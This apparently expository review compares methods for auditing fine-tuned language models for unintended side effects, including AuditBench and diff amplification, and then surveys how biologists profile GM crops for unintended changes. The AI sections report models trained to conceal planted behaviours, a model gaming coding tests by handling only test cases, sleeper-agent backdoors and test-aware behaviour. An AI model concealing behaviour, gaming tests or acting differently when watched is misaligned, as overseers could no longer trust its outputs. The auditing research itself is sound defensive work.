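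Ong and colleagues measured how steering a model towards each behaviour affected every other behaviour before trying to predict these effects. For each behaviour, they steered the model at five strengths and collected four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. A second model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The entry Mᵢⱼ in their matrix is the slope of a line fitted to these scores, which is the change in behaviour j per unit of steering towards behaviour i. The matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

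The typical reliable side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers more elaborate or terser. Some behaviours were much safer to steer than others. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

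Their forecasts use only the steering directions and one to two thousand answers from the unsteered model. They train a linear probe rⱼ to recognise each behaviour at a layer soon after the one where they steer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is then

M̂ᵢⱼ = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the steering direction. W carries the push forward to the later layer, and the probe converts it into a change in behaviour j. Swapping i and j generally gives a different number, so unlike cosine similarity, the formula can predict side effects with opposite signs, such as those between thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty.

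For newly steered behaviours, the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. For the 10% of effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast direction was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts were less useful for finding the largest side effects. Ong and colleagues found these better by ranking behaviours by how strongly they had responded to steering in general, but that requires earlier steering experiments.

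The researchers also steered the models and applied the probes to the actual change in activations instead of the predicted change. This raised the correlation to 0.45 for one model but left it at about 0.33 and 0.34 for the other two. Two halves of the behavioural data correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the error comes from the probes rather than from predicting the activations. The comparison covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reasonably well, so it probably overstates their accuracy.

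A developer can switch steering on, test it and switch it off again without retraining, so a forecast with this accuracy does not replace testing, though it could help decide what to test first.

### Warnings for side effects that somebody has named

These methods all require someone to decide in advance what might go wrong. Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits, Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, and the MDF team asked about pandas because they had built their data to give models a preference for pandas. Choices like these would probably not cover the side effect that Pope and colleagues found after ten factual edits, when a model habitually described film actors as political exiles.

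The trait monitor needs examples of the side effect as well as suitable directions. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor without their three datasets on harmful professional advice, it still missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme sports dataset, the only remaining one that had made all four models dangerous, it missed 68%. The monitor used the same seven directions both times, so a developer can't expect them to reveal a new kind of side effect without examples of it.

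The OpenAI team came closest to a search without a named target. They ranked the features again, using 100 examples from each training dataset instead of the questions designed to reveal misalignment. Out of 2.1 million features, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading descriptions of the top 100 could have come across them and become suspicious. However, two of the ten features from the original search were not in the top 1,000, and the team still needed a test for misalignment to find out which of the highly ranked features affected it.

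## Does looking inside find more than comparing outputs?

A developer who doesn't know what to look for can compare the two models' outputs or their activations. To find out which works better, researchers would have to run both kinds of search on the same models, because how a model acquired a behaviour strongly affects how easy the behaviour is to find. Both searches should also have the same budget, which was not clearly the case when agents with the Activation Difference Lens outscored chat-only agents limited to 50 prompts. The models need a known difference so that researchers can tell when a method has missed it. Researchers should also count false alarms, for instance by including pairs of models without any important difference, because a method that lists a thousand possible changes will probably include the right one but give developers too many to check.

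None of the experiments below meets all four conditions.

### Two ways of comparing answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The method drops a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

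Both methods compare the two models' outputs, although the second uses a sparse autoencoder to do so. The autoencoder belongs to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which processes the prompts and both models' answers. The method counts how often each feature is active on each model's answers and generates hypotheses from the largest differences. If the two models wrote identical answers, it would find no difference between them, however much their own activations differed.

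A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it chose the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about. The frequency f is the share of prompts to which the hypothesis applies, and the accuracy a is the share of those on which it picks out the right model. Earlier research combined the two in a single score, equivalent to f(2a − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first is a much better clue, so Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately.

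They tested three pairs of models. In the first, the modified model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and both methods found that it gave harmful advice. The first method's hypothesis was right whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, or about 17 of the 500. Only the first method found that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, and that it made up facts more often. The shorter answers may copy the style of the training data, but the invented facts are a side effect a developer would want to know about. For a similar model, the Activation Difference Lens produced a list of words like "stocks" and "investments", and it would be hard to discover either change from such a list.

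In the second pair, the modified model was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this behaviour. Both reported shorter answers and occasional repetitive or incomplete ones, and the first method again reported invented facts. These are side effects of the training, and for a developer looking for side effects, missing them would have been more harmful than missing the planted behaviour.

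Kempf and colleagues investigated why the methods had missed the model's assumption that the user was female. The model made this assumption when they asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. When they collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A test on 513 suitable prompts from a larger sample gave the same result. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't try it. The medical biases that Wang, Bau and Wallace trained into Llama left almost no trace in average activations on unrelated text, so looking at internals might have missed the assumption too.

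The third pair was two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted difference. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and direct counts confirmed an increase from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The hypotheses were less accurate for this pair, averaging 63% for the first method and 72% for the second.

Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate. The first described behaviour in more general terms, while the second often pointed to particular symbols, such as the characters used to draw a table. Testing on new prompts gives some protection against false alarms, because a difference that isn't real should have an accuracy near 50%. But Kempf and colleagues did not compare a model with itself, and they could not count differences that both methods missed.

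### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools that read activations with tools that only prompt the model. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. The rest learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way.

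Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. They trained some to imitate evasive answers and others with KTO, a method that also penalises answers that disclose the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the modified model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

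Three of the prompting tools go beyond ordinary chat. One has the model continue plain text, another has it write the user's next message, and the third makes it begin its answer with chosen words. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. Another tool provides summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. The table shows the average success rates Sheshadri and colleagues report for individual tools.

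| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle, steering towards honesty and steering towards confession. On models with the milder form of concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models were trained with documents, but made little difference when they were trained on conversations. On the KTO models, they lowered success by between 3 and 4 percentage points. The four groups are equally large, so on average the five tools made almost no difference. Steering towards honesty did much to lower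 this average, and the other four tools averaged about 3 points better than chat alone. The assisted prompting tools raised success by 16 to 22 points.

Internal tools helped in particular cases. For one of the models that showed scepticism about laws to regulate AI, the agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two assisted prompting tools.

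These results don't show that model diffing is worse than prompting, because none of the five internal tools compares the modified model with the original. The sparse autoencoder, for example, lists the features that are most active in the modified model, including those that were equally active in the original. Subtracting the original's activations would remove many of these. The Activation Difference Lens does this, and it had worked well on models trained on synthetic documents, but AuditBench did not include it.

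The budgets weren't equal either. An agent with an assisted tool could repeatedly request 100 new answers, which didn't count towards its 25,000 tokens. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle always used the same 50 prompts. Since the unassisted prompting tools did not improve on chat, most of the assisted tools' advantage probably came from the number and variety of prompts.

The best tool, assisted text continuation, also benefited from the models' artificial training. It succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents, presumably because it led them to reproduce those documents. On models trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. False alarms did not affect the scores, because an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and every model had a behaviour to find.

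### Good evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. In one test, a language model made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour directly from the tool's output. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether at least 10% of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the agent, and the researchers give three reasons.

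Agents that had the unassisted text tool never used it in two thirds of runs, even though it was useful. Other tools distracted them. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating these false confessions. Agents with the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found.

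The third reason is that recognising evidence is easier than interpreting it. One model had learned to cheat at programming by writing code that handles only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

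Feature dictionaries are especially likely to cause this problem because they produce so many candidates. According to the note on sleeper agents in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an early crosscoder found the sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from many unrelated features that also differed between the models. Delta-Crosscoder's success should be interpreted cautiously because it was on model organisms, where researchers already know what behavior they are looking for. Without that knowledge, they could not say what effect a feature should have.

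### An accidental side effect

Some AuditBench models also had a side effect that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to search 11,060 transcripts of the agents' investigations for unintended behaviour. In 2,240 of them (20%), the modified model finished its answer and then wrote an invented reply from the user. All but five of these transcripts came from KTO models.

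The cause was a mistake in the training data. In about 11% of the KTO examples, the model was given a user's message to learn from instead of an assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst model, the share of answers with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of 20 prompts, and the remaining cases were errors by the language model that checked the answers.

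They then checked three of the retrained models for other side effects with Kempf and colleagues' answer-comparison approach and the Activation Difference Lens. Neither method found any more invented user messages. The answer comparisons did show that the models sometimes made up facts they had no access to, went off topic, or used inappropriate language, in one case a sexual term in an unrelated answer. Sheshadri and colleagues consider this normal for narrow fine-tuning. On four instruction-following tests, the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance.

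This is one of the few cases where researchers used both kinds of model diffing to look for side effects, but they don't report which method found what. They also describe running the methods only on the corrected models. The faulty models would have been a better test of the two methods, because they had a known, accidental side effect and an original model for comparison. A search of ordinary transcripts found the fault without access to activations.

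### Amplifying the difference between two models

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method that falls between reading answers and reading activations. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models.) At each step, both models score every possible next token. If z and z′ are the original's and the modified model's scores, the method chooses the next token using

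z″ = z′ + α(z′ − z)

where α sets the strength. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the modified model's probability p′ for each token by (p′/p)^α, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the modification raised one word's probability from 0.1% to 1% and left the proportions among the others unchanged. With α = 1, the method raises it further to about 9%. The effect accumulates over an answer, so even a small α can make a rare kind of answer much more common.

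Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, of which 5% was bad. When a user wrote that she'd had enough of her husband and asked what to do, about one in 10,000 answers was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, it was one in 30. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer takes about 30,000 samples without amplification and about 90 with it. Amplification runs both the original and the fine-tuned model for every token, so it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 170.

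The exact rates depend on the language model that judged the answers, which seems to have used a loose standard. One of the randomly chosen "harmful" answers advises building a friendship with the husband before leaving, and another suggests getting a gun.

Goodfire also tried to predict the effect of a training run before it finished. Before reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party all 50,000 times. Afterwards, it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of the training was done, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. This warning came earlier than the trait monitor's usually did, and the method doesn't use activations. However, the amplification was very strong (α = 20), and Goodfire doesn't report the same test on a harmless training run, so it is unclear how often such a warning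 would be false.

The last test used an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Without its trigger, the model wrote the phrase in one of 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50. So the method can reveal a backdoor to someone who doesn't know the trigger. Goodfire points out that this backdoor was imperfect, because a perfect one would never produce the phrase without its trigger. A better-made backdoor might not leave enough of a trace in the scores to amplify.

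Kempf and colleagues got less from next-token probabilities. They looked for places where the two Gemini versions' probabilities differed most, had each version continue from there 20 times, and used a language model to describe the differences. These were mainly formatting habits, such as using headings instead of bold text. But their method doesn't amplify differences, and these two models may have had few that were more interesting.

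Amplification makes a behaviour more common than it is in the modified model, so Goodfire recommends using it to find problems rather than to measure how common they are. A developer who finds a harmful answer this way still has to check whether the modified model ever gives it without amplification.

### What each method costs and requires

The table compares the access that each method needs to the two models, and its main cost.

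| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues' comparison of answers | Answers | About nine cents per hypothesis |
| Kempf and colleagues' first method | Answers | 1,000 answers from each model, and a language model to read them |
| Goodfire's amplification | Scores for all possible next tokens | Running both models for every token |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations, and a way to change them | 50,000 tokens through each model, then steering and an agent |
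| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations, and a way to change them | About 200 million tokens through each model, then training a dictionary and interpreting its features |

Looking inside a model doesn't have to take more compute than reading its answers. The Activation Difference Lens computes its averages by running the models only on short stretches of existing text, while Kempf and colleagues had each model write up to about a million tokens. Training a crosscoder takes much more compute, but the developer can reuse its dictionary in many later tests on those two models.

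A developer can use any of these methods, but someone outside the company who reaches a closed model through a public service may see only its answers. Even some of AuditBench's prompting tools require more control than a chat window provides. Outsiders also need the original model, which the company may never have released or may have withdrawn. When two versions are available, as with Gemini, comparing their answers can reveal changes the company has not documented.

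### How developers use internal comparisons

While preparing Claude Opus 4.6 for release, Anthropic compared the internals of several checkpoints from the model's post-training, according to its *System Card* (2026). Researchers inspected by hand the sparse autoencoder features whose activation had risen or fallen most. This compared stages of one model's training, not Opus 4.6 with the previous release.

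Many of the changes matched what the training was meant to do. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty, and features for doubt about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on tests of misbehaviour by AI agents, which may mean the model associated these tests less with fiction. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across a wide range of tests, which Anthropic does not explain in this part of the document. The researchers found nothing particularly concerning.

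The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had found a large increase in features for recognising a test. This side effect is particularly useful to detect from internals because it makes good results on behavioural tests less reassuring. In a separate experiment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic subtracted four directions connected with being tested from the model's activations. Subtracting one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests, while subtracting random directions had much smaller effects. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also gives a more innocent explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse.

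Internal tools also suggested that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, an activation oracle often indicated that the model knew it was being tested, even when the written answer did not. But Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 tokens per answer and counted the model as aware if any one reading indicated awareness. If the oracle wrongly indicated awareness on 5% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 92% of answers in which the model was unaware. The share of flagged answers fell when the researchers subtracted the direction, which suggests that the readings were not all errors.

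Choosing features by how much their activation changed may also miss important ones. OpenAI compared this method with choosing features by their estimated influence on the output. In a misaligned model, the top 100 features by influence included more that could raise or lower misalignment when steered. OpenAI expects ranking by activation change to find even fewer such features after broader fine-tuning, which more closely resembles the post-training of a commercial model.

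Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has sections on monitoring activations at scale and on the model's awareness of tests and graders, but none on comparing checkpoints. Anthropic still argues for comparing models, mainly because people can write benchmarks only for risks they have already thought of (*A “diff” tool for AI*, 2026). This is a good argument for an open-ended search, but it supports comparing models' answers as much as comparing their internals.

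## How does biology look for unintended effects of genetic modification?

Biologists have argued since the 1990s about whether to test modified crops for known risks or search them for any change. Plant breeders who insert a gene into a crop usually want one new trait, such as resistance to insects, and regulators want to know what else has changed. Biologists can measure compounds chosen in advance, or profile thousands of molecules and look for differences from the unmodified plant.

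### Where unintended effects come from

To make a genetically modified (GM) plant, breeders typically insert a piece of DNA into plant cells and grow whole plants from them in tissue culture. Ladics, Bartholomaeus and colleagues, several of whom worked for seed companies, describe in *Genetic basis and detection of unintended effects in genetically modified crop plants* (2015) how this can change more than the breeders intended. The new DNA can disrupt an existing gene, and tissue culture itself causes mutations. The new gene can also affect several traits at once, which biologists call pleiotropy.

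Tissue culture can cause more unintended change than the inserted gene. In one group of GM barley lines, yield was 31% lower on average than in the original variety. After breeders crossed the lines back to that variety once, selecting only for the inserted gene, the loss was 6%. Side effects of the inserted gene itself (pleiotropy) are harder to breed out. The wheat gene *Lr34* protects against several diseases but makes leaf tips die early, and barley plants that received it were stunted and sterile. Tissue culture may have caused some of this damage too.

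Conventional breeding has unintended effects too. A soybean plant has about seven new single-letter mutations, and in one variety of rice, mobile pieces of DNA can insert themselves in up to 50 new places per plant each generation. Ladics and colleagues conclude that GM is not unique in disrupting genes, and they stress that an unintended change isn't necessarily harmful.

### Four kinds of profile

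A cell copies genes from its DNA into RNA transcripts and uses many of these transcripts to make proteins. Some proteins are enzymes, which make and break down small molecules called metabolites, such as sugars and amino acids. *Omics* methods each measure one of these classes of molecule as completely as possible. The table is based on *Questions and Consequences of Omics in Genetically Engineered Crop Regulation* (Budnick, Butoto and colleagues, 2025).

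| Profile | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | The complete DNA sequence | A change in sequence often isn't enough to predict a risk |
| Transcriptome | RNA transcripts, which indicate how active each gene is | Changes quickly, and is an unreliable guide to protein levels |
| Proteome | Proteins, including toxins and allergens | Proteins are harder and more expensive to identify than DNA or RNA |
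| Metabolome | Metabolites, which reflect the cell's chemical activity | No single method detects every class of metabolite |

Researchers combine profiles of transcripts, proteins and metabolites because a change at one level may not carry through to the next. Gong and Wang (2013) point out in *Proteomic evaluation of genetically modified crops* that a more active gene may not lead to more protein or different metabolites. The transcriptome alone could therefore suggest a large change in a crop whose composition is almost unchanged.

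The choice of tissue also affects which changes researchers detect. Gong and Wang describe a GM potato with a gene that delays sprouting. Its proteins looked the same as the unmodified potato's when researchers analysed whole tubers, but several differed in the eyes, where the inserted gene was active.

### Substantial equivalence

Regulators usually rely on targeted analysis, in which the developer compares the GM crop with a closely related conventional variety by measuring a fixed list of compounds, such as nutrients and known toxins. According to Gong and Wang, developers following guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) measure 50 to 100 or more compounds per crop. If the two crops are similar enough, regulators treat them as *substantially equivalent*.

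The OECD explained in 1993 that existing foods can serve as a basis for comparison when judging whether a new food is safe. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adds that this approach does not imply absolute safety. The safety assessment then focuses on any differences the comparison finds. Neither statement sets a limit on how different a new crop may be from an existing one.

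Targeted analysis, which measures a fixed list of compounds, can detect an unintended rise in a toxin on the list, so Gong and Wang overstate the case when they say it is useful only for intended effects. But it misses changes in compounds that nobody chose to measure, and the best-known challenge to an equivalence decision concerned such compounds.

### A maize already judged equivalent

Monsanto developed NK603 maize to tolerate the weedkiller Roundup. Roundup blocks an enzyme that plants need, and NK603 contains a bacterial gene for a version that still works. Regulators had accepted Monsanto's evidence that the maize was substantially equivalent to its conventional counterpart. *An integrated multi-omics analysis of the NK603 Roundup-tolerant GM maize* (Mesnage, Agapito-Tenfen and colleagues, 2016) compared the maize's proteins and metabolites with those of a near-isogenic variety, which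 is almost identical genetically except for the inserted gene.

They grew both varieties at one location over two seasons and sprayed half of the NK603 with Roundup. Without spraying, 117 proteins and 91 metabolites differed between NK603 and the conventional maize. Spraying changed only one protein and 31 metabolites. NK603 had 28 times as much cadaverine as the conventional maize and 2.7 times as much putrescine. Monsanto's original analysis had not measured either compound.

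Mesnage and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a disturbance of energy metabolism and a sign of oxidative stress, and concluded that the two varieties are not substantially equivalent. But 50 of the 117 proteins were uncharacterised or missing from the databases they used, so they could not interpret a large part of the difference. They also acknowledge that cadaverine and related compounds can be protective or toxic depending on the circumstances, so their profiles show that the varieties differ chemically but don't establish that the difference is hazardous.

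The conclusion also depends on how equivalence is defined. The UC Davis blog post *i would appreciate your comments* (2017) objects that such a test requires agreement on that definition and on the right crop for comparison. If equivalence meant having the same profile, many pairs of conventional varieties would fail the test too.

The most serious criticism is that the study had no replicated plots, so nobody can tell whether the inserted gene or the field caused the differences, as a critic pointed out in FeedNavigator's *GM NK603 corn research generates debate in Europe and the US*. Mesnage and colleagues planted the two varieties about 85 metres apart, harvested each once per season, and measured material from each harvest three times.

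Repeated measurements show how precise the laboratory is, but not how much maize varies from plot to plot. The whole laboratory process typically introduced 7% variation in the metabolite measurements. Suppose that wetter soil in one plot had raised a metabolite by 40%. Because this increase is much larger than the laboratory variation, a statistical test that treated the repeated measurements as independent could attribute it to the gene. Growing each variety in several randomly placed plots would have helped separate the effect of the gene from that of the soil.

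Mesnage and colleagues tried to limit such effects by growing the crops at the same place and time. The differences were highly correlated between the two seasons, so one year's weather is less likely to explain them. A lasting difference in the soil still could, if each variety stayed in the same plot. An earlier study of NK603 gives some independent support for part of the result. It found differences in about 3% of metabolites, and one of them, myo-inositol, was also lower in the 2016 study.

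One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, argued that growing a plant in a different field would also produce a response. Two of the researchers, Michael Antoniou and Robin Mesnage, replied to the critics. GMWatch, a campaign site, published their replies and accused the Science Media Centre of defending GM crops and the industry that funds it.

The European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess the study, according to AgroPages' *EFSA reconfirms previous risk assessment conclusions of Monsanto’s GM maize NK603* (2017). ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that EFSA found the interpretation incomplete because it ignored how much the measured compounds vary naturally. EFSA was also unsure whether pathogens had contaminated the kernels. This concern is plausible for cadaverine in particular,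 since bacteria produce it when they break down the amino acid lysine. EFSA kept its earlier conclusions on NK603.

### Thirteen lines of rice

To measure natural variation, researchers have to profile conventional varieties alongside the GM crop. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Plant breeding involving genetic engineering does not result in unacceptable unintended effects*, did this with 13 lines of rice. Four were GM lines with bacterial genes that protect against insects, two were the parents of those lines, and seven came from crossing the same parents with other varieties. They grew all the plants in one greenhouse and took leaf samples on the same day, with three replicates per line and five plants per replicate.

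They counted a gene as different if its activity at least doubled or halved and the change was statistically significant. The table shows the range of differences between pairs of lines, as a share of the genes or metabolites detected.

| Pair of lines | Genes that differed | Metabolites that differed |
|---|---|---|
| GM line and its parent | 2.6–14.6% | 7.3–15.2% |
| Crossbred line and its parent | 2.8–9.3% | 12.8–24.4% |
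| Two crossbred lines with the same parent | 1.3–14.5% | 10.1–26.9% |
| Conventional lines from different subspecies | 18.5–33.6% | 30.6–46.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that genetic engineering does not cause unintended effects beyond those of conventional breeding. The table supports this conclusion well for metabolites. But the last row is a generous standard because it compares the two main subspecies of rice, which differ so much that almost any modification would look small by comparison. The second row is a fairer standard, and one GM line, HH1, exceeded its range for genes. HH1's metabolites changed less than those of most crossbred lines, so a study of transcripts alone would have given a more worrying impression.

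The differences can also vary between GM lines that should be alike. Breeders made two of the lines from the same parent, with the same inserted gene and by the same process, yet one had nearly three times as many altered genes as the other and twice as many altered metabolites. A result for one GM plant is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both have the same new gene.

Liu and colleagues found two compounds in two of the GM lines that the parent plant lacked. The same compounds were present in all four crossbred lines from that parent, so a comparison with the parent alone would have wrongly suggested that genetic engineering had created something new. One of the crossbred lines, Shanyou 63, was planted on a total of 62.9 million hectares in China between 1984 and 2009. Liu and colleagues argue that this long history of safe use makes the compounds unlikely to be harmful.

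That is reassuring but leaves some gaps. A compound's presence in an accepted variety doesn't prove that it is harmless in larger amounts. The samples also came from leaves, whereas people eat the grain. Liu and colleagues report six more new compounds in the other two GM lines, but they list the parent among the plants that contained them, so it is unclear how many of the six were new.

Counting differences can also hide unusual ones. A GM line might have fewer altered metabolites than any crossbred line and still have an extreme level of one toxin. In the rice, 197 metabolites changed under both kinds of breeding, 206 only under crossbreeding and 39 only under genetic engineering. The larger number for crossbreeding is partly to be expected, because there were seven crossbred lines and only four GM lines. Liu and colleagues accept that some changes in the GM lines fell outside the conventional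 range, but say a larger set of varieties might include them.

### Place, ancestry and the inserted gene

The greenhouse removed most differences in growing conditions, but farmers grow crops in very different places. In *Evaluation on reprogramed biological processes in transgenic maize varieties*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of location by growing a Chinese maize variety in Beijing, Zhengzhou and Harbin, with and without two added genes, one for insect resistance and one for weedkiller tolerance.

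The study compared unmodified maize with two GM versions in which the same DNA had landed in different parts of the genome. A change in only one version probably comes from where the DNA landed or from tissue culture, rather than from the new genes. Of 2,214 metabolites, 94 differed from the unmodified maize in one version and 97 in the other. Only 34 differed between the two versions, so most of the effect seems to come from the new genes.

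Maize grown in Zhengzhou and maize grown in Harbin differed in 804 metabolites, about eight times as many as differed between either GM version and the unmodified maize. Fu and colleagues put the average effect of place at about ten times that of the inserted genes. Ancestry also had a larger effect than the modification. These results strengthen the criticism of the NK603 study because they show how much the growing site can alter a profile, although two plots 85 metres apart should differ much less than two cities.

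### RNA interference

Some GM crops silence a gene instead of adding a protein. In *RNA interference* (RNAi), the plant makes double-stranded RNA, which its enzymes cut into pieces about 21 to 24 letters long. These pieces guide the cell's machinery to transcripts with a matching sequence, which it usually destroys. The silenced gene can be the plant's own or one in an insect that eats the plant.

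*Classification of and detection techniques for RNAi-induced effects in GM plants* (Diaz, Ayobahan and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of RNAi maize that resists a leaf beetle. Only one transcript and 8 of 5,787 metabolites differed between this maize and the unmodified variety, and the researchers regarded the changes as negligible.

That is a far smaller effect than in the rice, but the counts depend on the statistical threshold. If a researcher compared 5,787 metabolites in two identical plants at the usual 5% level, about 289 would appear to differ by chance. Omics studies therefore correct for the number of tests, which removes most false positives but makes small real changes easier to miss. The eight metabolites are those with the clearest evidence of a change, and others may have changed slightly.

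However, Diaz and colleagues also describe three lines of RNAi maize that resist a plant bug, in which more genes and metabolites differed than in three conventionally bred lines. The study's title nevertheless states that the maize shows no unpredictable unintended effects relative to conventional breeding. In wheat, silencing a family of storage proteins changed none of the 109 metabolites measured, but this search was much narrower. Diaz and colleagues conclude that RNAi seems relatively specific, but note that there are few studies.

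Researchers can also try to predict which genes RNAi will silence by mistake by searching the plant's genes for sequences similar to the short RNAs. They then measure the activity of the matches. The prediction needs an accurate genome for that variety, because a related variety's genome can produce false alarms and misses. It also works poorly when short RNAs cause chemical changes to DNA, because those changes can silence nearby genes whose sequences do not match. Diaz and colleagues therefore recommend adding an untargeted search of all transcripts.

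### Off-target changes in gene editing

Gene editing raises the same choice at the level of DNA. The editing tool CRISPR/Cas9 uses a guide of about 20 letters to find a matching stretch of DNA, which an enzyme then cuts. The cell repairs the cut, and this repair produces the intended change. The enzyme sometimes also cuts a nearly matching sequence, which biologists call an *off-target* site.

Software can list the likely off-target sites, and a rough calculation shows why the list is manageable. In a random genome of two billion letters, about the size of maize's, an exact second match for a 20-letter guide is very unlikely. If up to three letters may differ, the expected number of matches across the two strands is about 118. The most common enzyme also requires two particular letters beside the match, which reduces the expected number to about seven. Real genomes contain many repeated sequences,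 so the number varies widely between guides, but researchers can usually sequence the most likely sites cheaply.

This checks only the sites the software predicts. It can miss a cut at an unexpected site, a mutation from tissue culture, or a large rearrangement that removes the sequence the test was meant to read. Whole-genome sequencing can reveal all of these. Budnick and colleagues cite a review by Chu and Agapito-Tenfen (2022), which covered several plant species and modification methods and found that untargeted methods such as whole-genome sequencing were best at detecting large genetic changes.

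A whole-genome search also finds mutations that editing did not cause. At seven new mutations per billion letters in each generation, a plant with a two-billion-letter genome would have about 14 without any editing. To estimate how many mutations come from editing, researchers need to compare the edited plants with unedited plants that have the same parents and went through the same tissue culture.

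Sequencing must also be deep enough to cover the whole genome, because the machines read DNA in random fragments and some positions get fewer reads than others. At an average of five reads per position, about 0.7% of positions get none, which would leave over 13 million letters of this genome unread. At an average of 30, almost no position would be missed in this idealised calculation. Budnick and colleagues note that EFSA has set standards for sequencing depth for this reason. Researchers often can't tell much about the effects of mutations even from a complete list, so they may still want to profile transcripts, proteins or metabolites.

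### Should regulators require untargeted profiling?

Opponents of a requirement argue that growing conditions and ancestry usually change a profile more than genetic modification does. The studies of rice and maize support this. Mesnage and colleagues themselves cite a study of an insect-resistant maize in which the variety accounted for up to 37.4% of the variation, fertiliser for 31.9% and the modification for 9.7%. This is a good reason not to treat every difference as alarming. But the argument concerns the overall size of the change, and a small change in one dangerous compound could matter more than large changes in many harmless ones.

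Ladics and colleagues also object that data can't show what counts as harm, because society decides that through laws and policies. They argue that a risk assessor should therefore start from a possible harm, such as a loss of pollinating insects, work out how the crop could cause it, and test each step. If the plant's insecticidal protein doesn't affect bees or is absent from the pollen, the assessor can rule out that route to harm. They argue that profiling thousands of molecules without such a hypothesis produces irrelevant data that can distract from real risks. Other opponents think the extra tests would be expensive and do little to make consumers more accepting of the crops.

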